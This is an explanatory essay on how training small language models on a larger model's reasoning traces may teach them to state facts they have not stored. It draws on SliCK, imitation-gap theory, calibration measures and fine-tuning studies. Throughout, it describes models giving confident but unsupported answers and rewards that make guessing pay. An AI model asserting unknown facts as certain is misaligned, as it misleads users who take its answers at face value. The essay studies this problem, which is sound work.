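# How training on a larger model's reasoning traces can teach a small model to assert facts it does not know

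## Reasoning traces, distillation and what a small model knows

Reasoning distillation trains a small language model on the written reasoning of a larger one. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and whatever it can recall about the world is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Building such a model takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers can copy one with much less effort by collecting traces from the large model, the teacher, and training a small model, the student, to reproduce them.

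Students trained this way do well in mathematics and programming but are less reliable on facts. Suppose a trace mentions that a village lies in a certain county. A teacher with several hundred billion parameters may well have stored that fact during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, but a student with seven billion may not have. According to one argument, the student then learns to make such statements without learning the facts behind them, which makes it more likely to assert things it never stored. Judging this argument requires understanding how the training works and what it means for a model to know something.

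### How a student learns from traces

The teacher first writes several responses to each question in a large set. Developers compare the final answers with reference answers and usually discard the responses that got it wrong, a step that goes by the name of rejection sampling. What remains becomes the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given text token by token. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes, here also written out by token:

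$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta}(r_i, y_i \mid x_i) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(z_{i,t} \mid x_i, z_{i,<t})$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $r_i$ the teacher's trace, $y_i$ its final answer, $z_i$ the trace and answer joined together, and $\theta$ the student's parameters. The loss is next-token cross-entropy. If the student gave the next word of the trace a probability of 0.9, that word adds 0.11 to the loss; at 0.001 it adds 6.9. Training pushes up the word's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push is strongest on the words the student gave the lowest probability. A place name that the student never stored is such a word. The formula has no term for whether the student knew the fact. Rejection sampling does not help, because it checks whether the response is correct, not whether the student knows the facts in it.

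Written traces also lose the teacher's probabilities, which older forms of distillation kept. In classical distillation, the student matches the teacher's whole probability distribution over the next token (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). Suppose the teacher gives one county 60% and another 40%. Classical distillation would pass on that split, but a single written trace names one county and carries no information about the other. Many traces for the same question would roughly restore the split. If the final answer depends on the county, however, a filter that keeps only correct responses removes the split again, leaving the teacher's wording as the only sign of any doubt it had.

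The rest of this discussion uses the recipe of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which released six student models alongside its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training set held 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems. An intermediate checkpoint of R1 wrote several responses to each, and the team kept only the correct ones, checking some by fixed rules and using DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, to judge others against a reference. The remaining 200,000 or so covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar requests, and came partly from DeepSeek-V3's own training data. Mathematics and code make up 75% of the examples and an even larger share of the text, since a mathematics example averages about 6,100 tokens and a general one about 1,400. The general examples supply only about 6% of the roughly 4.3 billion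 tokens.

The students started from open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned each one for two or three passes over the data without reinforcement learning, although the team expected that it would have improved them substantially. The R1 students are convenient to study because they differ from their starting models only by SFT on this one data set.

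The smallest student solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 49.9% to the student's 33.8%. GPQA requires knowledge as well as reasoning, so this reversal fits the idea that procedure transfers more easily than facts, but the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no test of plain factual recall for the students.

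In 2026 developers still train small models on fixed collections of teacher text. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* treats this as the practical choice for students of up to about 32 billion parameters, using public collections such as OpenThoughts and s1K, and notes that developers typically cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. In the newer practice, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) says it has rapidly become a core technique. Because the teacher then scores claims the student itself has made, the argument about unsupported facts applies mainly to training on fixed teacher text. Song and Zheng caution, however, that even a capable teacher can mislead once the student has gone wrong.

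### When a model knows a fact

Showing that a student model asserts facts it has not stored requires a test of what it has stored. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced such a test, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took short questions derived from entries in the public database Wikidata and gave them to PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. They put each question in ten different few-shot prompts, each beginning with four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, the model produced one greedy answer, with the most probable token chosen at every step, and sixteen sampled answers, with tokens chosen partly at random. SliCK categorizes each question by how many of the resulting 170 answers match the reference answer.

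| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, some wrong | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
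| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

In the last row, the reference answer for Benedict is Hubbard County. The model's greedy answers included Louisiana and New Mexico, and its sampled answers included Washington and Texas. None of the 170 answers was Hubbard County, so the fact is Unknown for this model. A single sampled "Hubbard County" would have made it WeaklyKnown, with a score of 1/160, and a single greedy one would have made it MaybeKnown. Below, "stored fact" means a fact in any of the first three categories, and "unknown example" means a training example in the last. For PaLM 2-S, 36% of the question set was Unknown and only 24% was HighlyKnown.

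The distinction between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is imprecise. If a model produces the right answer in 1% of samples, and the samples are independent, then all 160 samples will miss it about one time in five. A lucky guess can also make a question the model doesn't know look WeaklyKnown. Only 5% of the training questions that ask which country a place is in were labelled Unknown, against 53% of those that ask where a person was born. Part of that gap may reflect real knowledge, and part may arise because there are few countries to guess from. Still, the Unknown category is mostly reliable, since the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly no matter how Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned it afterwards.

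SliCK is harder to apply to reasoning models because it tests what a model can recall in a short, direct answer. A model that writes a trace first may recall more, so whether a fact counts as "unknown" depends on how the model is asked. DeepSeek's results hint at this. The base model behind R1 correctly answered 20.1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from that base by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone, answered 30.3%. Mathematics and coding problems are unlikely to have taught it the missing facts. The training more likely made facts it already knew easier to recall, although differences in prompting could account for some of the gain.

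### Having a fact, stating it, and being sure of it

PaLM 2-S did not know the fact about Benedict, yet the answers that Gekhman and colleagues print all name a place. The prompts contained only questions with answers, which encouraged an answer whether or not the model knew the fact. A model can also be confident without knowing a fact, because confidence concerns how its probability spreads over possible answers, right or wrong. If nine of the ten greedy answers had been Texas, the model would have been confident and the fact would still have been Unknown. Whether a model sounds confident depends on its wording. "It is in Texas" and "possibly Texas" can come from the same underlying probabilities, and wording is what a student copies most directly from a trace.

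Researchers use the word hallucination for several of these failures. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to content that is plausible but incorrect. Gekhman and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucination, which conflicts with the real world, from faithfulness hallucination, which conflicts with a document in the input, as when a summary misreports its source. Here the word means a plausible but false factual statement, made from memory unless the text says otherwise. Gekhman and colleagues measure something narrower, the questions that a model could answer before fine-tuning but gets wrong afterward. Those failures involve facts the model once knew, which is not quite what the argument about distillation predicts.

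If the argument is right, training on a larger model's reasoning traces should make a small model produce more unsupported assertions. An unsupported assertion is a factual claim that a model states without hedging even though it hasn't stored the fact. Such a claim can still be true. A model that guesses "Texas" for every unfamiliar American town will sometimes be right, and those answers are unsupported but aren't hallucinations. A model that gets a WeaklyKnown fact wrong on a given try does hallucinate, but the error isn't an unsupported assertion, because the model has stored the fact and failed to retrieve it.

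Instead of asserting an answer, a model can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. Accuracy alone does not distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. For example, two models might each answer 10% of a test correctly, but one gets the remaining 90% wrong, while the other gets 30% wrong and abstains on 60%.

Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

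$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 at 80% confidence, of which 10 are right. Confidence matches accuracy in the first bin and exceeds it by 0.55 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. A well-calibrated model does not necessarily abstain when it is unsure. If a model puts 5% confidence on each guess and gets 5% of them right, its calibration error is zero, but if it states every guess as fact, 19 in 20 of its answers are false.

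### The argument in four premises

Gekhman and colleagues call it a common conjecture that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make facts up. The same argument can be applied to reasoning distillation.

1. The teacher's traces assert facts that the student has not stored.
2. Training rewards the student for asserting them without making it store them reliably.
3. The readiness to assert carries over to new questions.
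4. Distilled students therefore make more unsupported assertions than the same models did before distillation.

The first premise could hold, because teachers do store more facts than students. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested R1 and several of the starting models for DeepSeek's students on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. R1 answered 28.5% correctly. The starting models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters answered between 5.1% and 9.7% correctly, and the one with 70 billion answered 21.9%. If the argument is right, its effect should be strongest in the smaller students and weak at 70 billion. But the traces may not contain the facts that the students lack. Three quarters of DeepSeek's examples are mathematics and code, and one would have to check the data to see how often such traces state facts about the world.

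The second premise claims that SFT rewards the student for asserting the fact and that the student fails to store it. The first claim follows from the loss function. The second needs experimental evidence, because the same gradient that makes "Hubbard County" more probable after "Benedict is in" could teach the student where Benedict is. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learns such examples slowly and makes more errors elsewhere once it has learned them.

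The argument depends mostly on the third premise. It requires the student to learn something general, roughly "when a fact is called for, supply one", and to apply it to questions that the teacher's traces don't cover. The student could instead learn to assert only the facts in its training data and otherwise behave as before, in which case the harm would be small. It could also learn a narrow habit, such as stating theorems without hedging in the middle of a proof, that doesn't affect its answer when somebody asks for a birthplace.

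The fourth premise, which is also the conclusion, compares the model before and after distillation, so the starting point matters as much as the result. If the base model already names a place for every question about Benedict, distillation cannot make it much readier to answer, because it can add unsupported assertions only where the base model would sometimes have abstained. A rise in wrong answers would not by itself show that the student had learned to guess, since fine-tuning might instead have damaged facts the model used to have. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to know which facts the model had stored at the start, and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately before and after distillation.

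## Why copying a better-informed teacher teaches guessing

The argument is older than reasoning distillation. Researchers first made it about behavior cloning, in which a model learns to act by imitating a demonstrator's recorded actions, without any reward. SFT is behavior cloning in which the actions are words. The demonstrator in early versions of the argument was usually a person, but the argument applies equally well when the demonstrator is another model.

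### From human demonstrators to teacher models

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Leo Gao, 2021) considers a model that knows less than the person it imitates. Someone with good common sense rarely needs to ask a clarifying question. A model trained on that person's behavior learns to ask just as rarely, although it needs the answers more often. Where the person acted on something they knew, the model has to guess, and it then continues as if it had observed what it guessed. Adding the missing information to the prompt would help, but people leave so much unsaid that some of it will always be missing, and the model gives no warning when it is. Gao thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already behaved this way but reports no experiment that isolates the cause.

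John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to factual questions in an April 2023 talk at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he compared a pre-trained model to a graph of linked facts and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. Suppose one fine-tuning example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains that fact, the model learns to read answers off the graph. Suppose another example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", and the graph does not contain that fact. This teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact. Both answers are correct, so checking the data for errors would not remove the problem.

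Schulman also discussed the Alpaca recipe, in which developers fine-tune a small open model on answers from a stronger one. The Decoder reports that he predicted a smaller network trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often. This is the original form of the argument about distillation, and The Decoder mentions no measurement behind the prediction.

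Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, wrote out the argument the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023). He applies it only to requests for a truthful answer from the model's own knowledge, which excludes summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. He argues that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it may generalize and learn to make things up. Goldberg concludes that a base model trained to replicate GPT's answers will learn to invent facts when it lacks knowledge that GPT had.

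Readers disputed this in the comments under Goldberg's text. One pointed to results for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, that showed fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than either before it or after reinforcement learning. Another replied that the published figure pools models of several sizes, and that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest. The figure counts details invented in tasks such as summarization, where the prompt supplies the facts. Goldberg had set such tasks aside. Because they test faithfulness to a source, the figure provides little evidence about recall from memory.

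### The best imitator averages over what it cannot see

The core of the argument is a short piece of mathematics. Let $x$ be the prompt, $a$ a response, and $h$ whatever the teacher knows that the student does not. The teacher writes $a$ with probability $\pi_T(a \mid x, h)$. The student has only $x$ to go on, so it can only choose a policy $\pi_S(a \mid x)$. Its expected cross-entropy loss on this prompt is

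$$L(x) = -\sum_h P(h \mid x) \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid x, h)\,\log \pi_S(a \mid x)$$

The student's term does not depend on $h$, so the sum over $h$ can be taken first. That produces the teacher's average behavior, $\bar\pi$:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,\pi_T(a \mid x, h)$$

$$L(x) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid x)\,\log \pi_S(a \mid x) = H(\bar\pi) + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

The entropy $H(\bar\pi)$ depends only on the teacher. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the average, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The best possible imitator therefore plays the teacher's average. Adding up the probabilities of every response that asserts an answer gives the student's rate of asserting:

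$$\pi_S(\text{assert} \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,\pi_T(\text{assert} \mid x, h)$$

If the teacher asserts something for every value of $h$, the right-hand side is 1. The student then always asserts something, even though it cannot tell which assertion is correct.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves this result for agents that see less of their surroundings than their teacher does. In its example, an agent chooses among several doors. The first always gives 1 point, but it opens only with a code that the agent could learn only by trial and error. The others need no code. One of them gives 2 points and each of the rest takes away 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2 points, so the imitator picks at random among the doors without a code. With four doors in all, it loses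 two thirds of a point on average, when it could have learned to gain 1 point every time.

When a language model doesn't know an answer, abstaining is the safe choice. A teacher that knows the answer has no reason to abstain, so the student sees few examples of abstaining. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same problem with exploration. An expert who already knows where things are never demonstrates how to look for them, so the imitator never learns to look.

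Applying the theorem to factual questions takes some care because the answer does not vary from one copy of a question to the next. Benedict, the town in Hubbard County from the SliCK examples, is always in the same place, so there is no hidden variable to draw, and a student with enough memory could learn the answer. Weihs and colleagues handle this with a function that maps each state of the world to what the student can perceive. They show that the student learns the teacher's average behavior over all states that look alike to it. Here a "state" is a question, and the student perceives what its parameters let it recognize about that question. A student that has never stored Benedict may recognize only a small American town. It will assert a location as often as the teacher does for small American towns in general, and spread its guesses over the places where such towns seem likely given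 what it has learned. In a similar extension by Gao, an agent that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely, even though both see the same problem.

This reading assumes that training does not change what the student knows. A commenter on Goldberg's text objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights also updates its stored facts, much as pre-training does. If the student learns where Benedict is, it no longer has to guess.

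Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, show that the training objective affects how well a student learns facts from its teacher. They used random lookup tables as facts, so that no entry could be worked out from another, and gave the teacher five tables that the student had never seen. Students trained by on-policy distillation with reverse KL, a loss that mainly penalizes the student for favoring tokens the teacher finds unlikely, scored only 13.1% on direct questions about those tables. Switching to forward KL, the direction used in the derivation above, restored much of the transfer. Imitation can therefore teach a student facts it did not know. However, the five tables held only 500 entries, while a reasoning trace may mention a village only once. The next section covers fine-tuning experiments that measure how quickly a model learns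 real facts.

The theorem also covers only the mix of situations in the training data. Goldberg writes that his argument provably holds, but the proof covers only the averaging step. It does not establish the third premise, that the habit spreads to new questions.

Copying a better-informed teacher does not teach guessing when the teacher's extra knowledge does not affect its actions. *RAIL* (2026) states the condition for imitation in general: given what the student observes, the teacher's action must not depend on anything else the teacher observes. A proof comes close to meeting this condition if every step follows from the problem statement and the student can follow the steps, but a step that relies on a remembered date or place name does not meet it. If this argument is right, training on traces should do the most damage where the teacher recalls facts and little where it calculates.

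### A worked example with 100 questions

In a hypothetical set of 100 factual questions, the teacher knows the answers to 90 and abstains on the other 10. The student knows 20 of those 90 answers and is right 5% of the time when it guesses on the remaining 80 questions.

If the student answers the same questions as the teacher, it gives 90 answers. It knows 20 of them and guesses the other 70, getting an average of 3.5 right and 66.5 wrong. A student that answered only what it knew would answer 20 questions and abstain on 80.

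| What the student does | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers whenever the teacher answers | 23.5 | 66.5 | 10 |
| Answers only what it knows | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Answers everything | 24 | 76 | 0 |

A student that lacks the teacher's knowledge can't tell which 10 questions the teacher would leave unanswered, but it can still match the totals in the first row on average. Suppose the student recognizes the 20 questions it knows, but the other 80 look alike to it. The teacher answered all of the 20 and 70 of the 80, so the best imitator answers all of the 20 and each of the others with probability 70/80, or 87.5%. This gives the same expected totals. The student can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, but that hardly changes its behavior, because training rewards it for matching the teacher's 87.5%.

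Copying does more damage when the teacher knows more that the student doesn't. If the teacher knew only 30 of the answers, including the 20 the student knows, copying would produce 9.5 wrong answers instead of 66.5. Weihs and colleagues found that students in one of their gridworld tasks did better with teachers whose view was closer to the students' own.

Developers who keep only correct responses can move a student from the first row of the table to the third. "I don't know" never matches a reference answer, so rejection sampling throws out the teacher's abstentions along with its mistakes. A student trained on the remaining responses never sees the teacher abstain. In DeepSeek's recipe, this is true of the reasoning problems, but the general examples may contain some abstentions.

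The student that consults its own knowledge has the lowest accuracy, at 20%. Ranking the students by score reverses that order only if the scoring rule deducts points for wrong answers. Answering like the teacher scores worse than abstaining only when the deduction exceeds 1/19 of a point per wrong answer.

Before training, a base model that answered all 100 questions would be in the third row, with 76 errors. Copying the unfiltered teacher would move it to the first row, with 66.5 errors, so distillation would make it slightly more cautious.

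### Calibrated probabilities and certain wording

The strongest objection is that a perfect imitator is not overconfident, even if the mathematics is correct. If the best imitator averages over everything it cannot know, its probabilities are exactly right given what it does know. For example, if the student can narrow Benedict down to 20 equally likely counties, it gives each one 5% and is right 5% of the time, so its calibration error is zero.

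That is true of the probabilities, but a user reads a sampled sentence. "Benedict is in Hubbard County" combines two choices with very different odds. The student makes a flat statement 87.5% of the time, because the teacher did so that often for questions of this kind. When it does, it names this particular county 5% of the time. The sentence sounds as certain as the teacher's would, and nothing in it shows the user that the student gave this county only a 5% chance.

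The student's uncertainty shows up if someone asks the same question repeatedly, since 20 sampled answers would include about 13 different counties. But most users ask only once. A system that always picks the most probable token would name the same county every time, and it would never abstain on such a question as long as its unhedged answers all begin with the same words. For its answers to express uncertainty, the student would need training text that hedges where the student is unsure, but the teacher hedges, if at all, where the teacher is unsure.

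Even the probabilities stop being a good guide once the model has written its guess down. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show why with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being told where the prize is, correctly gives each box a probability of one half. It then picks one, say box 1. In every example it learned from, a choice of box 1 meant that the prize was in box 1, so the model now predicts the prize with certainty:

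$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{chose box 1}) = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{chose box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The $do$ marks an action the model took itself. Such an action carries no information about where the prize is, because the model chose it without knowing. Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. They also note that sampling from the average is equivalent to drawing a state of the world at random and then acting as the expert would if that state were real. Gao makes the same point separately in a footnote.

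Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that does not know which arm is best, and treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them, tends to settle on an arm it chose early. This happens because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm, while a missed payout is only three times as likely if it is not. So pulling arm 3 and getting nothing still doubles the imitator's odds that arm 3 is best. In two of the three runs they print, the imitator settled on a wrong arm. When it treated its pulls as its own, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs.

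Ortega and colleagues also work through the case of a language model, where the actions are tokens. The model predicts each word from all the text before it, and it treats words it has just sampled the same way as words written by a knowledgeable author. A county named at 5% probability in the third line of a reasoning trace can therefore serve as an established fact in the tenth. The final answer only repeats that county, so it may get a probability close to 1, and the model would look confident if measured only at that step. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the text so far already settles what the hidden knowledge would have told the model, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more. An obscure fact that is missing from the prompt falls into the second category.

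Real students do not imitate their teachers perfectly. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that standard distillation suppresses the variability of a student's outputs instead of reproducing the teacher's. A student with this defect would concentrate its guesses on a few counties, while a perfect imitator would spread them over 20. Its probabilities would no longer be calibrated, so even the narrow defense that they are would fail.

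*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines students that distillation had made worse and reports that they picked up the teacher's overconfidence, most commonly on questions that require retrieving a fact. The paper suggests that the teacher's own training may be partly to blame, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers may reward guessing. If so, the student would be copying a teacher that also guesses, and the gap in knowledge between them would matter less. However, the paper's cases are a poor test of the averaging account, because they were chosen from prompts that the student had solved by majority vote before distillation and failed afterwards. The student probably knew the fact before distillation in most of these cases, so the failures could also be explained by distillation erasing the fact or making it harder to recall.

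### Copying a demonstrator who knows less

The same averaging produces the opposite error when the teacher knows less than the student. If the teacher knows 20 of 100 answers and abstains on the other 80, while the student knows 90, including the teacher's 20, a faithful copy answers 20 questions and says "I don't know" to 70 that it could have answered. Gao describes such a model collecting information and then discarding it, so that its decision is as poor as the human demonstrator's. He considers this less dangerous than guessing, though it wastes effort and can make a model look less capable than it is.

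Both errors can occur in one student. Even a much larger teacher will lack some facts that the student has, since the two learned from different text. Goldberg expects a model trained to copy GPT to abstain on some questions that it could answer but GPT could not. According to The Decoder, Schulman makes a related point, that training on incorrect answers can lead a network to withhold information. Withholding should be the rarer error in reasoning distillation, because the teacher usually knows more than the student and a filter for correct answers removes most of the abstentions that the student would learn from.

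### Whether a model can consult its own knowledge

Schulman's solution has two steps. Supervised examples first show the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. They can't show it when to do so, because the people who write them don't know what the model knows. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when. The model answers in its own words and receives a score, and over many attempts it learns what The Decoder calls "behavioral boundaries". This works only if something inside the model distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it cannot. Without such a difference between the Star Wars question and the Han Solo question, rewards could not teach the model to treat them differently.

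Schulman thought models do have such a signal, at least for simple questions. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has since used one to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. It attached probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and used their output as the reward in reinforcement learning. Goodfire reports that this cut hallucinations by 58%, but that figure applies when the probes also run alongside the finished model, so it does not show how much of the improvement would remain without them. The result still suggests that a 12-billion-parameter model, about the size of a typical student, contains usable information about whether its claims are true.

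A reasoning model might also check itself in writing by recalling a fact several ways and comparing the results. But its first guess would already be in the text, and the work of Ortega and colleagues suggests that the model will treat that guess as evidence that the guess is right.

The other requirement is a reward that makes abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model whose guess is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if

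$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the student should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $c = 3$, when it is more than 75% sure. With $c = 0$, any guess is worth making, even one the student is only 5% sure of. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the theoretical computer scientist Santosh Vempala argues that post-training commonly works this way, penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Gao expected reinforcement learning to encourage calibration because a badly calibrated agent earns less reward, but a model scored this way loses no reward by always guessing.

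Goldberg proposes giving a correct answer a high score, an abstention a middling score and an error a strongly negative score, but warns that the balance is hard to get right. Too harsh a penalty teaches the model to abstain on everything. The method OpenAI was using when Schulman spoke could not assign such scores, because its reward model predicted which of two answers a person would prefer and gave no useful measure of how much better that answer was. In a long answer, one wrong detail among many correct ones is also hard to find and hard to penalize by the right amount.

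Imitation can also make guessing harder to correct with reinforcement learning, which strengthens only what the model already does occasionally. Goldberg notes that a model may never produce "I don't know" in the first place. If copying has left abstention with a probability of 0.1%, a training run that samples 16 responses to each question will see an abstention on about 1.6% of questions. Weihs and colleagues find a similar problem in their door example. An agent that first imitates the teacher and then trains on reward does worse than one that trains on reward alone, because it has to unlearn guessing before it can find the code for the safe door. Schulman and Goldberg therefore advise starting with some supervised examples of abstaining. DeepSeek's students had no reinforcement learning after SFT, so no later training corrected any readiness to answer that they had copied from R1.

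## What fine-tuning on unknown facts does to a model

The averaging argument doesn't settle whether a student that trains on a fact it lacks ends up storing it, or whether a readiness to answer spreads to questions outside the training data. Those questions need experiments, and much of the evidence comes from two 2024 studies of models that are now old. Gekhman and colleagues, who devised the SliCK categories, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, and a team led by Katie Kang at UC Berkeley fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. Later work reuses their designs on newer models. Both 2024 studies rely mainly on short questions and answers, so applying their findings to reasoning traces requires extrapolation.

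### How PaLM 2-S learned facts it lacked

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share that were Unknown to the model. The questions covered twelve kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which label represents a musician. No person, place or other entity in the training questions appeared in the test questions, so the model could answer the test questions only from what it had stored in pre-training. Training updated all of the model's parameters and ran for 50 passes over the data, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. They call this convergence. They also report results with early stopping, keeping the version of the model that scored best on a separate development set, usually from between the fifth and tenth pass.

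The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. At the early-stopping point, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. SFT can therefore put new facts into a model, but it took many repetitions. Perfect accuracy on the training questions shows only that the model can correctly answer questions it has already seen. These results support a weaker form of the second premise: training rewards the assertion well before the model stores the fact.

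Adding Unknown examples lowered test accuracy, but every training set had the same size, so the drop could have come from having fewer Known examples to learn from. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the Unknown examples and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy. At convergence, the models trained without the Unknown examples were more accurate, and the gap grew with the share of the original set that had been Unknown.

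A linear fit summarizes the pattern across training sets and passes:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{Known}}$ and $N_{\text{Unknown}}$ count the training examples of each kind that the model has learned so far, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and accuracy is in percent. The fit explains 86% of the variation. If half of a training set is Unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, and the model trained on such a set fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% at convergence. The fit underestimates the drop for a set made up entirely of Unknown examples, predicting at most 8.3 points when the actual drop was 11.7.

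Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent at the early stop and then at convergence.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
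| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The model trained only on Unknown examples mostly lost facts it had known best. Its accuracy on the 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, a loss of roughly 980 correct answers. It lost about 440 more on the MaybeKnown questions and gained only about 200 on the WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions.

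### Why early stopping hides the harm

Early stopping selects a version of the model that has learned most of the examples that help it but few of the Unknown examples, which harm it. A developer who tests only that version will therefore conclude that the Unknown examples are harmless. After another 40 passes over the same data, the same developer would conclude that they are harmful.

Early stopping only partly protects the model. Even when stopped early, the model trained only on Unknown examples answered 52.9% of MaybeKnown questions correctly, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on MaybeKnown examples. The Unknown examples had done little damage by then, but they had taken the place of more useful ones. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that a single stopping point may not suit a training set with many tasks, since performance on each peaks at a different time. DeepSeek's data is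 such a set, with its mixture of mathematics, code, writing and factual questions.

DeepSeek trained its students for two or three passes over the data, fewer than the five to ten at which PaLM 2-S did best. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two training runs differ in almost every other respect. Going by passes alone, the students probably stopped before learning many unknown facts and forgot little of what they already knew. But if a fact appears in 50 different traces, a student trains on it 50 times in every pass, so it could learn the fact in fewer passes.

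### Why half-known facts help most

Training on MaybeKnown examples, which the model answers correctly under some prompts and not others, gave the best overall result, better even than training on HighlyKnown examples, which contain only facts the model already knows. Training on HighlyKnown examples preserved those facts but left accuracy on MaybeKnown questions almost ten points lower than training on MaybeKnown examples did.

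The loss function may explain this. When the model already gives the right answer a probability close to 1, training hardly changes anything. A MaybeKnown example leaves more room for improvement, and the model can improve by retrieving something it has stored, so it practices recall. An Unknown example also produces a large loss, but the model has nothing to retrieve, so it can lower that loss only by memorizing the answer or getting better at guessing. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They conclude more cautiously that MaybeKnown examples are essential for handling similar questions well at test time.

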